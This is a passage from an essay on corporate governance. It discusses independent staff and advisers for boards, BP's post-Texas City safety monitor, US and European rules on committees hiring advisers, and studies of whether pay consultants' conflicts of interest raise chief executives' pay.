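Board staff are company employees who work for the board or one of its committees rather than for management. They stay on from one meeting to the next, whereas a board retains an outside lawyer or consultant for one task. A part-time director seldom has the records or the statistical skill to find harm like the extra deaths in nursing homes, but board staff could have both.

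### Between two meetings

A chemical company's board might read in its papers every two months that the plants carried out 96% of safety-critical inspections on time. A director with 300 hours a year for the whole company will probably accept the figure. An analyst working for the board's safety committee could spend a week checking it.

She would first agree the question with the committee's chair. Inspections deserve a week of her time because a missed one can cause an explosion, and because the on-time rate may help decide plant managers' bonuses. She would then find in the maintenance system that 1,000 inspections had fallen due and the plants had done 768 on time. Managers had moved the dates of 200 others and left them out of the calculation, so they reported a rate of 96% (768 out of 800). Measured against the original dates, the rate was 77%.

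Before she tells the board, she asks the plant managers about it. They explain that half of the 200 inspections were on units shut for repair, where there was nothing to inspect. She checks the shutdown dates and accepts the point. That leaves 900 inspections, 85% of them done on time. If she had gone to the board with 77%, the managers could have shown that she was wrong, and they would have been slower to help her next time.

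She gives the directors one page with both percentages, the managers' explanation, and a question for the head of operations about why the plants put off 100 inspections on units that were running. After the meeting she writes down what he promised, and two months later she checks whether the 132 late inspections have taken place. Directors who meet six times a year easily lose track of such promises.

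This takes about 40 hours and access to the maintenance system, and outside directors rarely have either. Board 3.0's strategic analysis office would do similar work on strategy, but a board could assign its staff to any subject.

### What makes staff independent

The analyst will be careful not to upset whoever decides her pay and her next job. If the head of operations writes her appraisal, she may not question the 96% figure. The committee chair should hire her, set her pay and be the only person who can dismiss her. In practice, a director who visits every two months will rely on the human resources department, which works for the chief executive, to suggest a salary and a bonus. The department can safely run the payroll, provided that the chair writes her appraisal and decides her salary and bonus.

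Promotion is more difficult, because an office of four people has few senior posts to offer. An ambitious 30-year-old will want to move into the business, where the managers she has been checking do the hiring. A company could bar her from moving for two years, though that would put off some good candidates. It could hire people near the end of their careers, who have less to gain from managers but may share their assumptions. Or it could recruit from audit firms and regulators and expect people to return there, which gives them a reason to protect their reputation for thoroughness.

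A board staff member's access to data matters as much as her pay. If she has to ask the head of operations for a spreadsheet, he learns what she is looking into and chooses what goes in the spreadsheet. If she can read the maintenance system directly, she doesn't have to go through him. Companies have good reasons to restrict some files, such as medical records and certain legal advice. A workable rule would give board staff access to everything unless the general counsel refuses in writing and sends a copy of the refusal to the committee chair, so that the directors know what their staff cannot see.

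Managers should see her drafts, since they caught the mistake about the units under repair, but they should not be able to rewrite them. They could have a week to reply in writing, and the directors would then read her paper and the reply together. She also needs to be able to speak to the chair alone, or employees worried about a plant will not confide in her.

Long service has the same drawback for staff as for 3.0 directors, because they get to know the managers as well as the company. But if an analyst needs a year to learn the systems, a three-year term gives the board only two good years, while a six-year term gives it five. Longer, staggered terms would preserve some institutional memory while bringing in newcomers.

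### From Goldberg's proposal to the "information gap"

By 1972 Arthur Goldberg was an outside director of TWA, one of the largest US airlines. He had been President Kennedy's first secretary of labor and the main architect of the 1955 merger that created the AFL-CIO, the US union federation (Shils 1997, *Arthur Goldberg*). He had also been a Supreme Court justice and ambassador to the United Nations. He proposed that TWA's outside directors form a committee with a small staff of experts who would answer only to the board. The board turned him down, and he resigned. He had needed the consent of colleagues he was criticising for relying on management, and any director who asks for staff today faces the same difficulty.

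Melvin Eisenberg, who set out the monitoring board, argued that legal rules should make directors independent and also assure them of adequate and objective information. The reformers of the 1970s took up only independence. *The Independent Corporate Board* (Karmel 1984) describes a decade of pressure over who sat on boards. The SEC endorsed audit committees of outside directors in 1972, the year of Goldberg's proposal, and the New York Stock Exchange later required independent ones. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, and a committee of the American Bar Association both favoured boards with a majority of outsiders. An exchange can check a director's business ties with a questionnaire, but would struggle to check whether he is well informed. Karmel, a former SEC commissioner, doubted that there was enough political consensus to require independent majorities by law,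 so a legal right to staff was even less likely.

Stephen Davis, a senior fellow at Harvard Law School's corporate governance programme, revived the argument in 2019 in *Closing the Information Gap*. He writes that independent boards are not workable as they stand, because management has "a virtual continuous monopoly on data and insights" about the company. He points out that directors nominated by activist hedge funds already have analysts supporting them. The other directors on those boards face a "double information gap", since both the activists' nominees and the managers know more than they do.

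He adds that most governance codes provide only for independent advice in special circumstances. He proposes that investors ask every company how its board informs itself the rest of the time, and that codes require boards to explain this. He accepts that staff cost money, may cause friction with managers and could end up relying on those managers anyway, so he would let smaller companies keep a few advisers on retainer instead.

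Davis can name only a handful of companies that have tried something like this. After the financial crisis, AIG appointed one secretary for its board and another for the corporation. Nissan announced an office of the board after the downfall of its chairman, Carlos Ghosn. Davis, who was an outside adviser to the Nissan committee that proposed reforms, gives no evidence on how any of these boards performed afterwards. Nissan's board meetings under Ghosn lasted 19 minutes on average, which would have left directors no time to discuss what a staff had found.

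### The company secretary and the German board offices

At most companies the closest thing to board staff is the company secretary, who prepares the agenda and the papers. Davis praises secretaries' professionalism but notes that they, or the general counsel who often does the job, are accountable to management. Under the British governance code, the whole board decides whether to appoint or remove the secretary. This protects her from sudden dismissal, but the chief executive may still influence her pay and workload. If the chair asks her privately whether the chief executive has played down a lawsuit, she has to inform on someone she works with every day. If she is also the general counsel, she may have advised him on the lawsuit.

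German companies have two boards, and executives sit only on the management board. The supervisory board appoints the executives and can generally dismiss them, as Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) explains. But in a survey by the law firm Hengeler Mueller, *Supervisory boards' organisation* (2024), 69% of supervisory board members said their board had no office of its own. The management board organised the supervisory board's work at 71% of companies, up from 61% a year earlier, and about three-quarters of supervisory boards had no budget.

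Offices are more common among the biggest companies. In *German Corporate Offices in Transition*, Pietralla and Blickle (2026) of the leadership advisory firm Russell Reynolds studied 40 companies, most of them large and listed, and found three arrangements.

| | Board office under the general counsel | One office shared by both boards | Fully separate board office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the office answers to | General counsel, who reports to the chief executive, often with a secondary line to the supervisory board's chair | Often the general counsel | Its own reporting line, often through the chair's chief of staff |
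| Full-time staff | 3 to 4 | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |
| Main backgrounds | Law (about 60%) | Law (about 50%), business (about 40%) | Business or strategy |

An office under the general counsel is the most common arrangement. Pietralla and Blickle describe the general counsel as a "buffer" between the office and the chief executive, but the general counsel reports to the chief executive, which weakens that protection. Fully separate offices are rarer, and the two warn that staff in them may find it harder to coordinate with managers and may learn less about the company's operations. In their view no arrangement suits every company, and much depends on how well the chair and the chief executive get on. That is sensible, but a board needs independent staff most when the chair and the chief executive have fallen out.

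One former general counsel said that he had moved between the two for 25 years "without causing major damage", and that "it was close at times". Most people who answer to two bosses presumably avoid conflict by leaving some things unsaid, which would be hard for any survey to detect.

The offices' work matters more than their place on the organisation chart. About 80% of those in the Russell Reynolds study mainly administer and coordinate, and only about a fifth take charge of planning the supervisory board's meetings and agenda. In Hengeler Mueller's survey of people who organise supervisory boards, the most common task was logistics, at 87%, followed by preparing documents and taking minutes. Only 31% advised board members on technical matters, and the survey's list of tasks does not include checking management's figures. So even at large German companies, a board office rarely has analysts.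 Three or four lawyers can improve an agenda and make sure that papers arrive on time, but they are unlikely to go into the maintenance system and recount the inspections.

### Staff for the trustees of mutual funds

Independent staff have a clearer job in US mutual funds. A fund is legally separate from the firm that manages its money and has its own trustees or directors. A 1940 law requires at least 40% of them to be independent of that firm. They approve the manager's fees, choose the fund's auditors and watch for conflicts of interest, as the Putnam Funds (2022) told their shareholders. According to Putnam's *Trustees and fund performance*, the Putnam funds' trustees select their own administrative staff, auditors and lawyers, who are independent of the managing firm.

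The arrangement exists because investors and managers openly disagree about fees. In a letter to the SEC, the chairman of the Putnam Funds (2004) gave the example of a firm with $462 billion in its funds, whose average fee of 0.545% brought in more than $2.5 billion a year. He argued that a chair who worked for the managing firm would negotiate differently from one who did not.

Staff can pay for themselves in such a negotiation. The trustees oversaw about 100 funds with $96 billion in 2008, according to the Putnam Funds' *Comments on Proposed Commission Guidance for Mutual Fund Directors* (2008). If ten staff cost $3 million a year, a fee cut of about 0.003 percentage points would cover their cost. Staff also have good information to work with, because rival funds publish their fees and results, and managers cannot easily hide a fee from the trustees who approve it.

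Board staff would not necessarily catch misconduct inside the managing firm. Putnam's funds had an independent chairman from June 2000, but in 2003 regulators accused the managing firm of letting some of its own fund managers trade in and out of their funds for quick profits, at other investors' expense. The chairman wrote in his letter that trustees should insist on clear rules and a process for enforcing them, and he was right that no chair could police thousands of employees day by day. A staff with access to trading records could have tested a sample of them, but only if someone had thought to check for such trades.

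Fund trustees' staff are the best working example of independence, because their jobs depend on people outside the managing firm. Their success with fees would be hard to repeat with safety at a chemical plant, because there is no published benchmark for comparison.

### BP's independent expert

BP gave its board a safety expert in 2007, and his appointment met many of the conditions for independence. On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City had killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to the US Department of Energy (2007). That August the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, issued its first urgent recommendation, calling on BP to set up an independent panel to examine the company's safety management, safety culture and oversight of its refineries. BP set up the panel, chaired by former secretary of state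 James Baker.

The panel reported in January 2007. Its central finding, as quoted by CBS News, was that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its refineries were safe. Most injuries at a refinery come from falls, cuts and vehicles, while process safety means keeping flammable liquids and gases inside the pipes and tanks. A refinery's injury rate can fall every year while its valves corrode, because a big explosion is so rare that the risk of one hardly shows in the rate until it happens.

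The panel made ten recommendations, and BP promised to carry out all of them. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, one was that BP's board should appoint an independent monitor for at least five years to report to it annually on the company's progress. The panel also recommended that the board publish a report each year.

In May 2007 BP (2007) announced that its board had appointed L. Duane Wilson, a chemical engineer who had sat on the Baker panel and knew what it had found. He had spent four decades at Conoco and its successor, ConocoPhillips, before retiring at the end of 2002, so he had no career at BP to protect. He would serve for at least five years and report to the chair of the board's safety, ethics and environment committee rather than to the refineries' managers. BP did not announce any staff for him, and the committee, not Wilson, would write the published report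 based on his assessment. Even so, few people working for a board have had as much protection.

Despite his standing, Wilson was asked only to assess how far BP had carried out the panel's recommendations at its five US refineries, and he reported on its progress each year. On 20 April 2010, when his minimum term had two years left, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The well was outside Wilson's remit because BP's exploration business was drilling it.

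Drilling dropped out of scope through a series of reasonable steps. The Chemical Safety Board was responding to a refinery accident, so it asked about refinery oversight, though it also asked about safety culture across the company. It wanted the panel to include experts from aviation, space exploration, nuclear energy and the undersea navy, evidently because it thought lessons about dangerous technology apply across industries. The panel examined corporate culture but directed its recommendations at the refineries. When BP then asked Wilson to check the recommendations, his task was a list of things to finish at five sites, so a careful expert could do it perfectly without visiting a rig.

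Yet the panel's central finding applied equally to drilling. On the day of the blowout, executives of BP and of Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. The same measure had reassured BP about safety at Texas City.

A wider remit might not have prevented the disaster. BP, Transocean and the contractor that cemented the well made the critical decisions over days and hours, and an annual report to a board committee would not have caught a crew misreading a pressure test. Wilson's experience was in refining, but he could still have asked the exploration business how it measured the risk of a blowout and told the committee if the answer was injury rates. The directors would then have known that the business lacked a proper measure of that risk, even if they could not have judged the safety of the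 well themselves.

According to Davis, BP enlarged its board's own secretariat after the spill to cover subsidiaries as well as the centre of the company. BP's directors therefore had a secretariat and an independent safety expert before the accident, but nobody whose job was to look at drilling.

When a board writes its staff's remit after an accident, it tends to describe the accident. It could instead describe a hazard, such as any operation that could kill several people at once, and tell its staff to ask where else in the company each serious finding might apply. The usual objection is that this would spread a small staff too thin. A full-time expert has about 2,000 hours a year, which allows 400 for each of five refineries but only 40 for each of 50 sites.

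He could spend more time at some sites than at others, though. Four hours at each of the 50 would be enough to ask what its managers measure and whether those measures would warn them of an explosion. That would take 200 hours and leave 360 for each refinery.

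## The legal power of board committees to hire their own advisers

BP's board could appoint Duane Wilson because the whole board wanted him. A committee that wants to hire an expert against the chief executive's wishes is in a weaker position, because the chief executive usually sits on the board and the finance chief controls the budget. US law solves this problem for a few committees by letting them hire advisers and requiring the company to pay.

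| | Who may hire | Whom | Who pays | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 301 | Audit committee of a listed company | Lawyers and other advisers | The company, as much as the committee thinks appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Dodd-Frank Act, section 952 | Compensation committee of a listed company | Pay consultants, lawyers and other advisers | The company, at a reasonable rate set by the committee | Not mentioned |
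| Federal Reserve rules for large banks | No hiring power for the risk committee | – | – | Chief risk officer, who works for the bank |
| Investment Company Act rule | Independent directors of a mutual fund | Employees, advisers and experts | No funding clause | Covered |
| Delaware company law | The board, or a committee acting for it | Anyone | The company, if the board agrees | Allowed |

### Audit committees

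The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made audit committees fully independent. Section 301 of the Act also lets an audit committee engage "independent counsel and other advisers" whenever it decides that it needs them for its duties. The company must provide whatever funding the committee considers appropriate.

Stock exchanges enforce this power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, an exchange may not list the securities of a company that breaks the rule and does not correct the violation. A chief executive who refused to pay the committee's lawyers would therefore put the company's listing at risk.

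When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it reasoned that a committee and its advisers would both be less willing to confront managers who controlled the advisers' pay. It had asked whether to cap spending on advisers, and nearly everyone who replied opposed a cap, arguing that the committee members' legal duties and the rest of the board would prevent abuse. The SEC set no cap. It also accepted a suggestion that companies pay the committee's ordinary administrative expenses.

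The rule does not mention staff. An accountant on a yearly retainer who works two days a week for the committee would come close to being board staff, and the company would have to pay her as an adviser. It is less clear that the company would have to pay a salaried analyst. Her salary might count as an administrative expense, but the SEC gave no examples of such expenses.

Companies whose securities are not listed on an exchange fall outside the rule, however large they are.

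### Compensation committees

Section 952 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave compensation committees a similar power. Under the SEC's 2012 rule, the committee may hire a pay consultant, lawyer or other adviser "in its sole discretion", and it is directly responsible for choosing its advisers, setting their pay and overseeing their work. The company must fund reasonable pay for these advisers, but the rule does not require it to fund the committee's administrative expenses.

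Before choosing an adviser, the committee must consider:

- other services that the adviser's firm provides to the company;
- how much of the firm's revenue comes from the company;
- the firm's policies for preventing conflicts of interest;
- the adviser's business or personal ties to members of the committee;
- any shares in the company that the adviser owns;
- the adviser's or the firm's ties to the company's executives.

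Congress wrote the first five factors and the SEC added the last. After considering all six, a committee can still hire an adviser who does badly on every one. Several investor groups and the AFL-CIO wanted committees to use only independent advisers, but the SEC answered that the Act only requires committees to consider independence. A committee may also take advice from consultants whom managers hired. It does not have to oversee those consultants, and the duty to fund the committee's own advisers does not cover them.

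The compensation committee rule exempts smaller companies and any company where one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. If a founder controls a company through special voting shares, its compensation committee may therefore have no guaranteed money for advisers, though it may need them most when it disagrees with the founder. The audit committee rule has no such exemption.

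### Risk committees at large banks

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank holding company with assets of $100 billion or more to have an independent committee that deals only with risk. The committee must meet at least quarterly under an independent chair, and at least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. A similar requirement applies to bank holding companies with assets of $50 billion or more. The chief risk officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, much as Walker wanted in Britain, and the bank must pay the officer in a way that does not discourage honest assessments.

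The rule has no clause that lets the committee hire advisers or makes the bank pay for them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021) comes closer. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, it describes an effective board as one with "the capacity to engage third-party advisors and consultants". But the guidance describes what supervisors look for and does not bind a bank as a rule would.

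An audit committee's power to hire advisers has no effect until the committee uses it, but the Federal Reserve's rules on liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to meet its cash obligations, require a review whether or not a director asks for one. At least once a year, reviewers who are independent of the managers who raise the bank's funds must assess whether its liquidity controls work. They must report serious problems in writing to the board or the risk committee. However, these reviewers are bank employees, and the rule gives the risk committee no say over their pay or promotion.

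### Fund directors, who may hire employees

Of these federal rules, only those for mutual funds explicitly give directors the power to hire employees. The SEC's *Investment Company Governance* (2004) introduced this power after the trading scandals at Putnam and other fund management firms. The SEC thought these firms could often dominate a fund's board through their "monopoly over information about the fund" and their control of the board's agenda. Davis makes nearly the same complaint about ordinary companies.

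The clause is now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of terms used in this part*. It is one of several conditions that a fund must meet to use any of ten exemptions from the Investment Company Act, such as permission to spend the fund's money on marketing. The SEC's staff estimated that about 90% of funds use at least one of the exemptions. The US Chamber of Commerce sued over two other conditions, that a fund have an independent chair and a 75% independent board, and a court struck both down in 2006. The Chamber did not contest the clause on staff.

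The SEC had a particular reason to think about employees, because a fund generally has none, as the SEC has noted elsewhere, and its officers usually work for the firm that manages it. The fund's directors can therefore borrow finance staff only from the firm they are supposed to check.

The SEC's staff knew of no cost from the clause, because directors typically already had this power under state law and did not have to use it. This suggests the clause changed little. It does help a director who wants to hire someone, because colleagues can no longer object that the directors lack the authority. They can still object to the expense, which would normally come out of the fund's assets and so reduce investors' returns.

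Fund directors face a stricter test than compensation committees when they hire a lawyer. A majority of the independent directors must decide that any recent work the lawyer did for the managing firm was too limited to affect the lawyer's judgement. They must record their reasons and review the decision every year. A compensation committee only has to consider its six factors, without reaching a conclusion about them.

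### Relying on experts and inspecting records

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where company law lets the board hire whomever it likes and delegate that authority to a committee. The law doesn't guarantee the committee any money.

Section 141(e) of the Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on an outside expert if the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence and the expert was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf. Since the section covers reports from employees, it also covers a paper by board staff.

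The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court refused it to directors of Trans Union, who had approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting after relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. He had not studied the price properly. Directors with more skill than an ordinary person must also apply it, according to an outline of directors' duties by the law firm K&L Gates (2012). A retired chemical engineer on a safety committee may therefore find it harder to justify accepting a weak report than an accountant on the same committee would.

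Section 141(e) makes it safer for directors to use experts but gives them little reason to pay for independent ones. If nothing suggested the figure was wrong, the chemical company's directors could accept their managers' claim that 96% of inspections were on time and be as well protected as directors who had paid an engineer to recount. The chief executive can also choose the expert "on the company's behalf".

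Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives each director the right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to court, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. This right does not depend on a board vote, so a lone dissenter at an airline could use it to see the maintenance records. Arthur Goldberg, by contrast, needed TWA's board to agree to his staff of experts.

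The right covers records, though, and does not oblige an engineer to explain them or run a new test. Advisers hired by an audit committee under Sarbanes-Oxley have a similar difficulty, since the rule requires the company to pay them but not to give them access to data.

### The gap for safety and technology committees

Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank give only audit and compensation committees the funded power to hire their own advisers. The New York Stock Exchange also expects nominating committees to have sole authority over the search firms they use to find directors. No general US rule appears to give a safety or technology committee the same funded power.

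Suppose the chemical company's safety committee wants to hire an outside engineering firm for $300,000 to test the pressure relief valves at three plants. If the audit committee wanted to spend that much on checking the sales figures, the company would have to pay. The safety committee's chair has to persuade the full board or the executives who run the plants, unless the committee's charter already provides for the spending. The rule also requires the audit committee to set up a confidential, anonymous way for employees to report concerns about accounting, but it requires nothing similar for reports of faulty valves.

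Delaware's courts expect directors to make some effort to monitor safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Directors can meet this standard with reports from managers, so it does not oblige them to hire independent advisers.

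A board can fill the gap through a committee's charter, the document that sets out the committee's job and powers. It can copy the audit committee's wording into the safety committee's charter, and it can go further than the federal rules by covering permanent staff and access to data. But if the charter says the committee may hire advisers "in consultation with management", then before the engineers have signed a contract, the head of operations will learn which plants they plan to visit.

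A charter is weaker than a listing rule, because the board that wrote it can change it by majority vote, and no exchange will delist the company for ignoring it. The board could therefore revoke the safety committee's power to hire advisers as soon as the committee first tried to use it.

A company could instead make safety part of the audit committee's job. The audit committee can hire advisers for any of its duties, and the text does not limit those duties to accounting. Audit committees are already taking on risks outside finance, such as cybersecurity, according to the programme for the webcast *Audit Committees in Action* (2022). But companies choose audit committee members largely for their financial knowledge, and Walker thought those at British banks were already overloaded. As a compromise, the company could make the two committees jointly responsible for safety reviews, so that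 the audit committee could hire the engineers and the safety committee could question them.

### Britain and Germany

British and German rules cover more subjects than the US ones. Under the 2010 UK Corporate Governance Code, boards were expected to give directors access to independent professional advice at the company's expense when the directors judged it necessary, and to give every committee enough resources. This applied to safety committees as well as audit committees, but a company could choose not to comply if it explained why.

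Section 111 of the German Stock Corporation Act lets the supervisory board inspect the company's books, records and assets, and appoint experts to do so for particular tasks. It combines access to company information with the power to hire, which the US rules treat separately, and it applies to safety as much as to accounts. Because the appointments are for particular tasks, the power suits advisers better than permanent staff. Most German supervisory boards have no budget of their own, so a board may have to ask the executives for money before using this power.

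### Why directors may not use the power

It is hard to find out how often committees hire their own advisers. US companies must disclose consultants' role in setting executives' pay but generally do not have to report which advisers an audit committee has hired.

Compensation committees at large companies usually have a consultant, but the American Bar Association told the SEC that many small companies use no pay consultant. *Independent Director Rules for Mutual Funds* reports that many smaller funds, to save money, do not hire a lawyer for their independent directors. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum (2013) advises independent directors to employ their own advisers "when necessary", which leaves the directors to judge when they need one.

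Cost only partly explains why committees hire pay consultants more readily than safety experts, because a large company can easily afford $300,000 for engineers. Pay comes up every year, consultants sell ready-made comparisons with competitors, and a committee needs something to show shareholders who object to a bonus. The need for a safety expert is less obvious, because a director usually has to suspect a problem before asking for one. Directors who hear only from managers may have no reason to be suspicious, so the power to hire advisers is least useful to poorly informed boards.

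Hiring an adviser also takes time. A chair who spends 20 hours choosing a firm, agreeing what it will examine and arranging access has used a fifteenth of a typical director's hours for the year. And managers may take the request as an accusation.

Regular reviews would help with both suspicion and embarrassment. A charter could require the safety committee to commission one outside review each year on a subject of its choice, much as the Federal Reserve makes banks review their liquidity controls. Managers would then have less reason to take offence when outside engineers arrived, and directors would not need to spot a problem first.

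## Conflicts of interest among advisers hired by boards

A committee with the power and money to hire an adviser can still get advice that suits the managers it oversees. The best evidence on how this happens concerns the consultants who advise boards on executives' pay. About 90% of large US companies use one, according to *Compensation Consultants* (Chacon, Gordon and Yore, 2025). Researchers can study them more closely than other advisers because companies publish what the chief executive earned and, since late 2006, the SEC has required them to name their pay consultants.

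A pay consultant collects figures on what other companies pay, picks a group of similar companies for comparison, and recommends an amount and a mix of salary, bonus and shares. The committee decides, but critics say many committees simply follow the recommendation.

### How a consultant can come to serve the chief executive

Many consulting firms that advise a board committee on pay also sell other services to the same company, such as running its pension plan. Executives control those other contracts, which are often much larger. A firm that earns $200,000 from the committee and $2 million from contracts the executives control has a reason not to annoy the chief executive. Researchers call this the cross-selling conflict.

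A firm that sells only pay advice still wants the company to hire it again next year. Warren Buffett asked in 2017 what consultant would get another assignment after recommending that a chief executive's pay be in the bottom quarter. This worry assumes that the chief executive influences which consultant is hired. If the directors control that decision, the hope of repeat business should make a consultant more careful, because the directors can dismiss one whose advice was too generous.

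A consultant who wants to please a chief executive can justify higher pay with accurate figures by changing which companies are in the comparison group. Suppose five similar companies pay their chief executives $8 million, $9 million, $10 million, $11 million and $12 million, and a board aims for the middle of the group, $10 million. If the consultant drops the company that pays $8 million because it has become too small, and adds a larger one that pays $13 million, the middle rises to $11 million. Each change may be reasonable. Roel Campos, then an SEC commissioner, warned in 2007 that consultants could nearly always find figures to support high pay, even if they reported directly to the board. Armstrong, Ittner and Larcker (2012), in *Corporate Governance, Compensation Consultants, and CEO Pay Levels*, quote him but also cite two studies of comparison groups that disagree. One linked the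 choice of companies mainly to economic factors, and the other found that poorly governed companies chose groups that led to higher pay.

Pay can also rise without any manipulation. Few boards want to tell investors that their chief executive is below average, so most aim to pay at the middle of the group or higher. Each company that raises its pay to reach the middle moves the middle up for the others.

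### The congressional report of 2007

*Executive Pay* (2007), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, measured the cross-selling conflict with fee data that companies did not publish. The staff asked six leading consulting firms what they had earned from the 250 largest US public companies between 2002 and 2006. In 2006, 179 of these companies named one of the six as their pay consultant, and 113 of them also bought other services from it. These 113 companies paid their consultants an average of $2.3 million for the other services and $220,000 for the pay advice. Johnson & Johnson paid more than $11 million for other work and about $160,000 for pay advice.

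Eighty of the 113 companies did not tell investors about their consultant's other work, and 30 described the consultant as "independent". One of those 30, MetLife, had paid its consultant more than $7 million for other services.

| Companies in 2006 | Median pay of the chief executive |
|---|---|
| The 25 whose consultants earned most from other work relative to pay advice | $12.5 million |
| All those whose consultants also did other work | $8.7 million |
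| Those whose consultants did no other work | $7.5 million |

The gap between the first and last groups was 67%, but companies in the first group also tended to be larger, and larger companies pay more. The staff acknowledged this and wrote that the figures "suggest, but do not prove" that conflicts raise pay. The data also did not show whether the board or management had hired each consultant.

The Republican staff replied in *Minority Staff Response To the Majority Staff Report* that the admission defeated the report's central claim, that boards were free to reject a consultant's advice, and that the majority had ignored the firms' safeguards. Towers Perrin, for example, did not let anyone who advised a company's board on pay manage the firm's wider relationship with that company. But the majority staff had found a Towers Perrin advertisement for a pay consultant whose duties included cross-selling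 and whose goal was at least $750,000 in revenue from all services in the first 12 months. A consultant with that target has a reason to consider the firm's other business, even if someone else manages the relationship.

The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Hearing Examines Executive Pay and Compensation Consultants* reports that the specialist firms, which sold only pay advice, told the committee that such internal policies did not work. These firms competed with the larger firms for clients, so they had an interest in saying so.

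### Studies of the first disclosures

Once companies began naming their consultants, academics could study many more companies and allow for differences in their size. Conyon, Peck and Sadler (2009) used US and British data in *Compensation Consultants and Executive Pay*. They found that chief executives generally earned more at companies with consultants, and that shares and options made up more of their pay. But they found little evidence that pay was higher, or contracts worse, when the consultant also did other work for the company.

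Carter (2009), an accounting professor at Boston College, sent the SEC a study of 755 S&P 1500 companies that she had written with Brian Cadman and Stephen Hillegeist. They could not see consultants' fees, so they used three indirect measures of conflict: whether the company disclosed that its consultant did other work, whether the consultant was a specialist, and whether the company bought a lot of non-audit services from its auditor, which suggested that it tolerated conflicts of interest. After allowing for size, growth prospects, profitability and industry, they found no consistent link between these measures and the chief executive's pay, and no consistent evidence that conflicts weakened the connection between pay and performance. Carter told the SEC that concerns about consultants' independence "may be overstated".

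These substitutes were imprecise. Only 22% of the companies disclosed that their consultant did other work for them, and the congressional staff had shown that most companies with conflicted consultants did not disclose the conflict. Some of these companies must therefore have been in the comparison group, which would make any difference harder to detect. Two consulting firms gave the researchers confidential fee data as a check, and the correlation between disclosure and the actual fee ratio was only 0.23.

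Murphy and Sandino (2010), in *Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants*, found that chief executives in both the US and Canada earned more when the pay consultant also provided other services. In Canada, pay was also higher where the fees for other services were large compared with the fees for pay advice. The result evidently depended on how they measured these conflicts of interest, because a 2008 draft had found no such effect. They also found that pay at US companies was higher when the consultant worked for the board than when it worked for management, the opposite of what they expected. Perhaps boards that are about to approve a generous package are more likely to want their own consultant to defend it.

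### Bad advice or weak boards

Conflicted consultants and high pay can go together for two reasons. The consultant may persuade the board to pay more than it otherwise would, or the board may already be willing to overpay and choose a consultant who will justify the decision. A more independent consultant should bring pay down in the first case, but in the second a new rule about consultants will probably change little, because the board will find another adviser who agrees with it.

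Comparing pay at companies with and without consultants cannot separate the consultants' influence from the effect of weak boards. Suppose 50 companies have weak boards and pay their CEOs $6 million, another 50 have strong boards and pay $4 million, and consultants have no influence on pay at any of them. If 45 of the companies with weak boards and 25 of those with strong boards use consultants, average pay is about $5.3 million at companies with consultants and $4.3 million at those without. The boards account for the whole difference of almost $1 million.

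Armstrong and colleagues tested this on about 2,100 companies, 87% of which used pay consultants. In ordinary regressions that allowed for company size, performance, the chief executive's experience and similar factors, the clients of most consulting firms paid between 26% and 39% more than companies without a consultant. The researchers then paired companies that were alike on these measures but used different consultants or none. The gap shrank, but companies without a consultant still paid less, by a median of about $190,000.

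Finally, they matched the companies on governance quality. The measures included how many directors were executives, how many sat on several boards, how many outside directors had joined under the current chief executive, and whether some shares carried extra votes. After this matching, the remaining differences were no longer statistically significant, either between consulting firms or between companies with and without consultants.

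This explains much of the disagreement with the congressional report. Company size alone accounted for 58% of the variation in pay in Armstrong and colleagues' sample, and the congressional staff had not adjusted for it. Most of the academic studies adjusted for size but used few measures of governance. Before the governance match, the largest gap was at clients of Frederic Cook, where pay averaged $1.2 million more than at similar companies. Cross-selling is an unlikely explanation, because Frederic Cook was a specialist with no other services to sell.

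The matched results favour the idea that weak boards cause high pay, but they do not rule out a role for consultants. Weaker governance was associated with higher pay among the clients of most consulting firms, but not among companies without a consultant. A weak board may find it easier to overpay when it can point to an expert's report. But the group without consultants had only about 275 companies, so a real link would have been harder to detect in that group.

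Later studies have not settled the matter. In *Compensation Consultants and the Level, Composition, and Complexity of CEO Pay*, Murphy and Sandino (2020) found that companies with consultants still paid more after they matched companies on governance and compared each company with itself over time. They attributed part of this to conflicts of interest, but most of it to consultants making pay plans more complex and changing their composition. Executives usually expect a larger package when more of their pay is in shares, which may fall in value. In *Do compensation consultants drive up CEO pay*, Conyon (2019) likewise found that consultants at British companies tied pay more closely to performance, and warned that standard methods were less likely than matching to reveal how consultants affect pay. *Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay*, another British study, found that consultants increased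 total pay in a way consistent with the upward drift of benchmarks, but cast doubt on the idea that powerful chief executives hired them for that purpose.

### What happened after companies had to disclose fees

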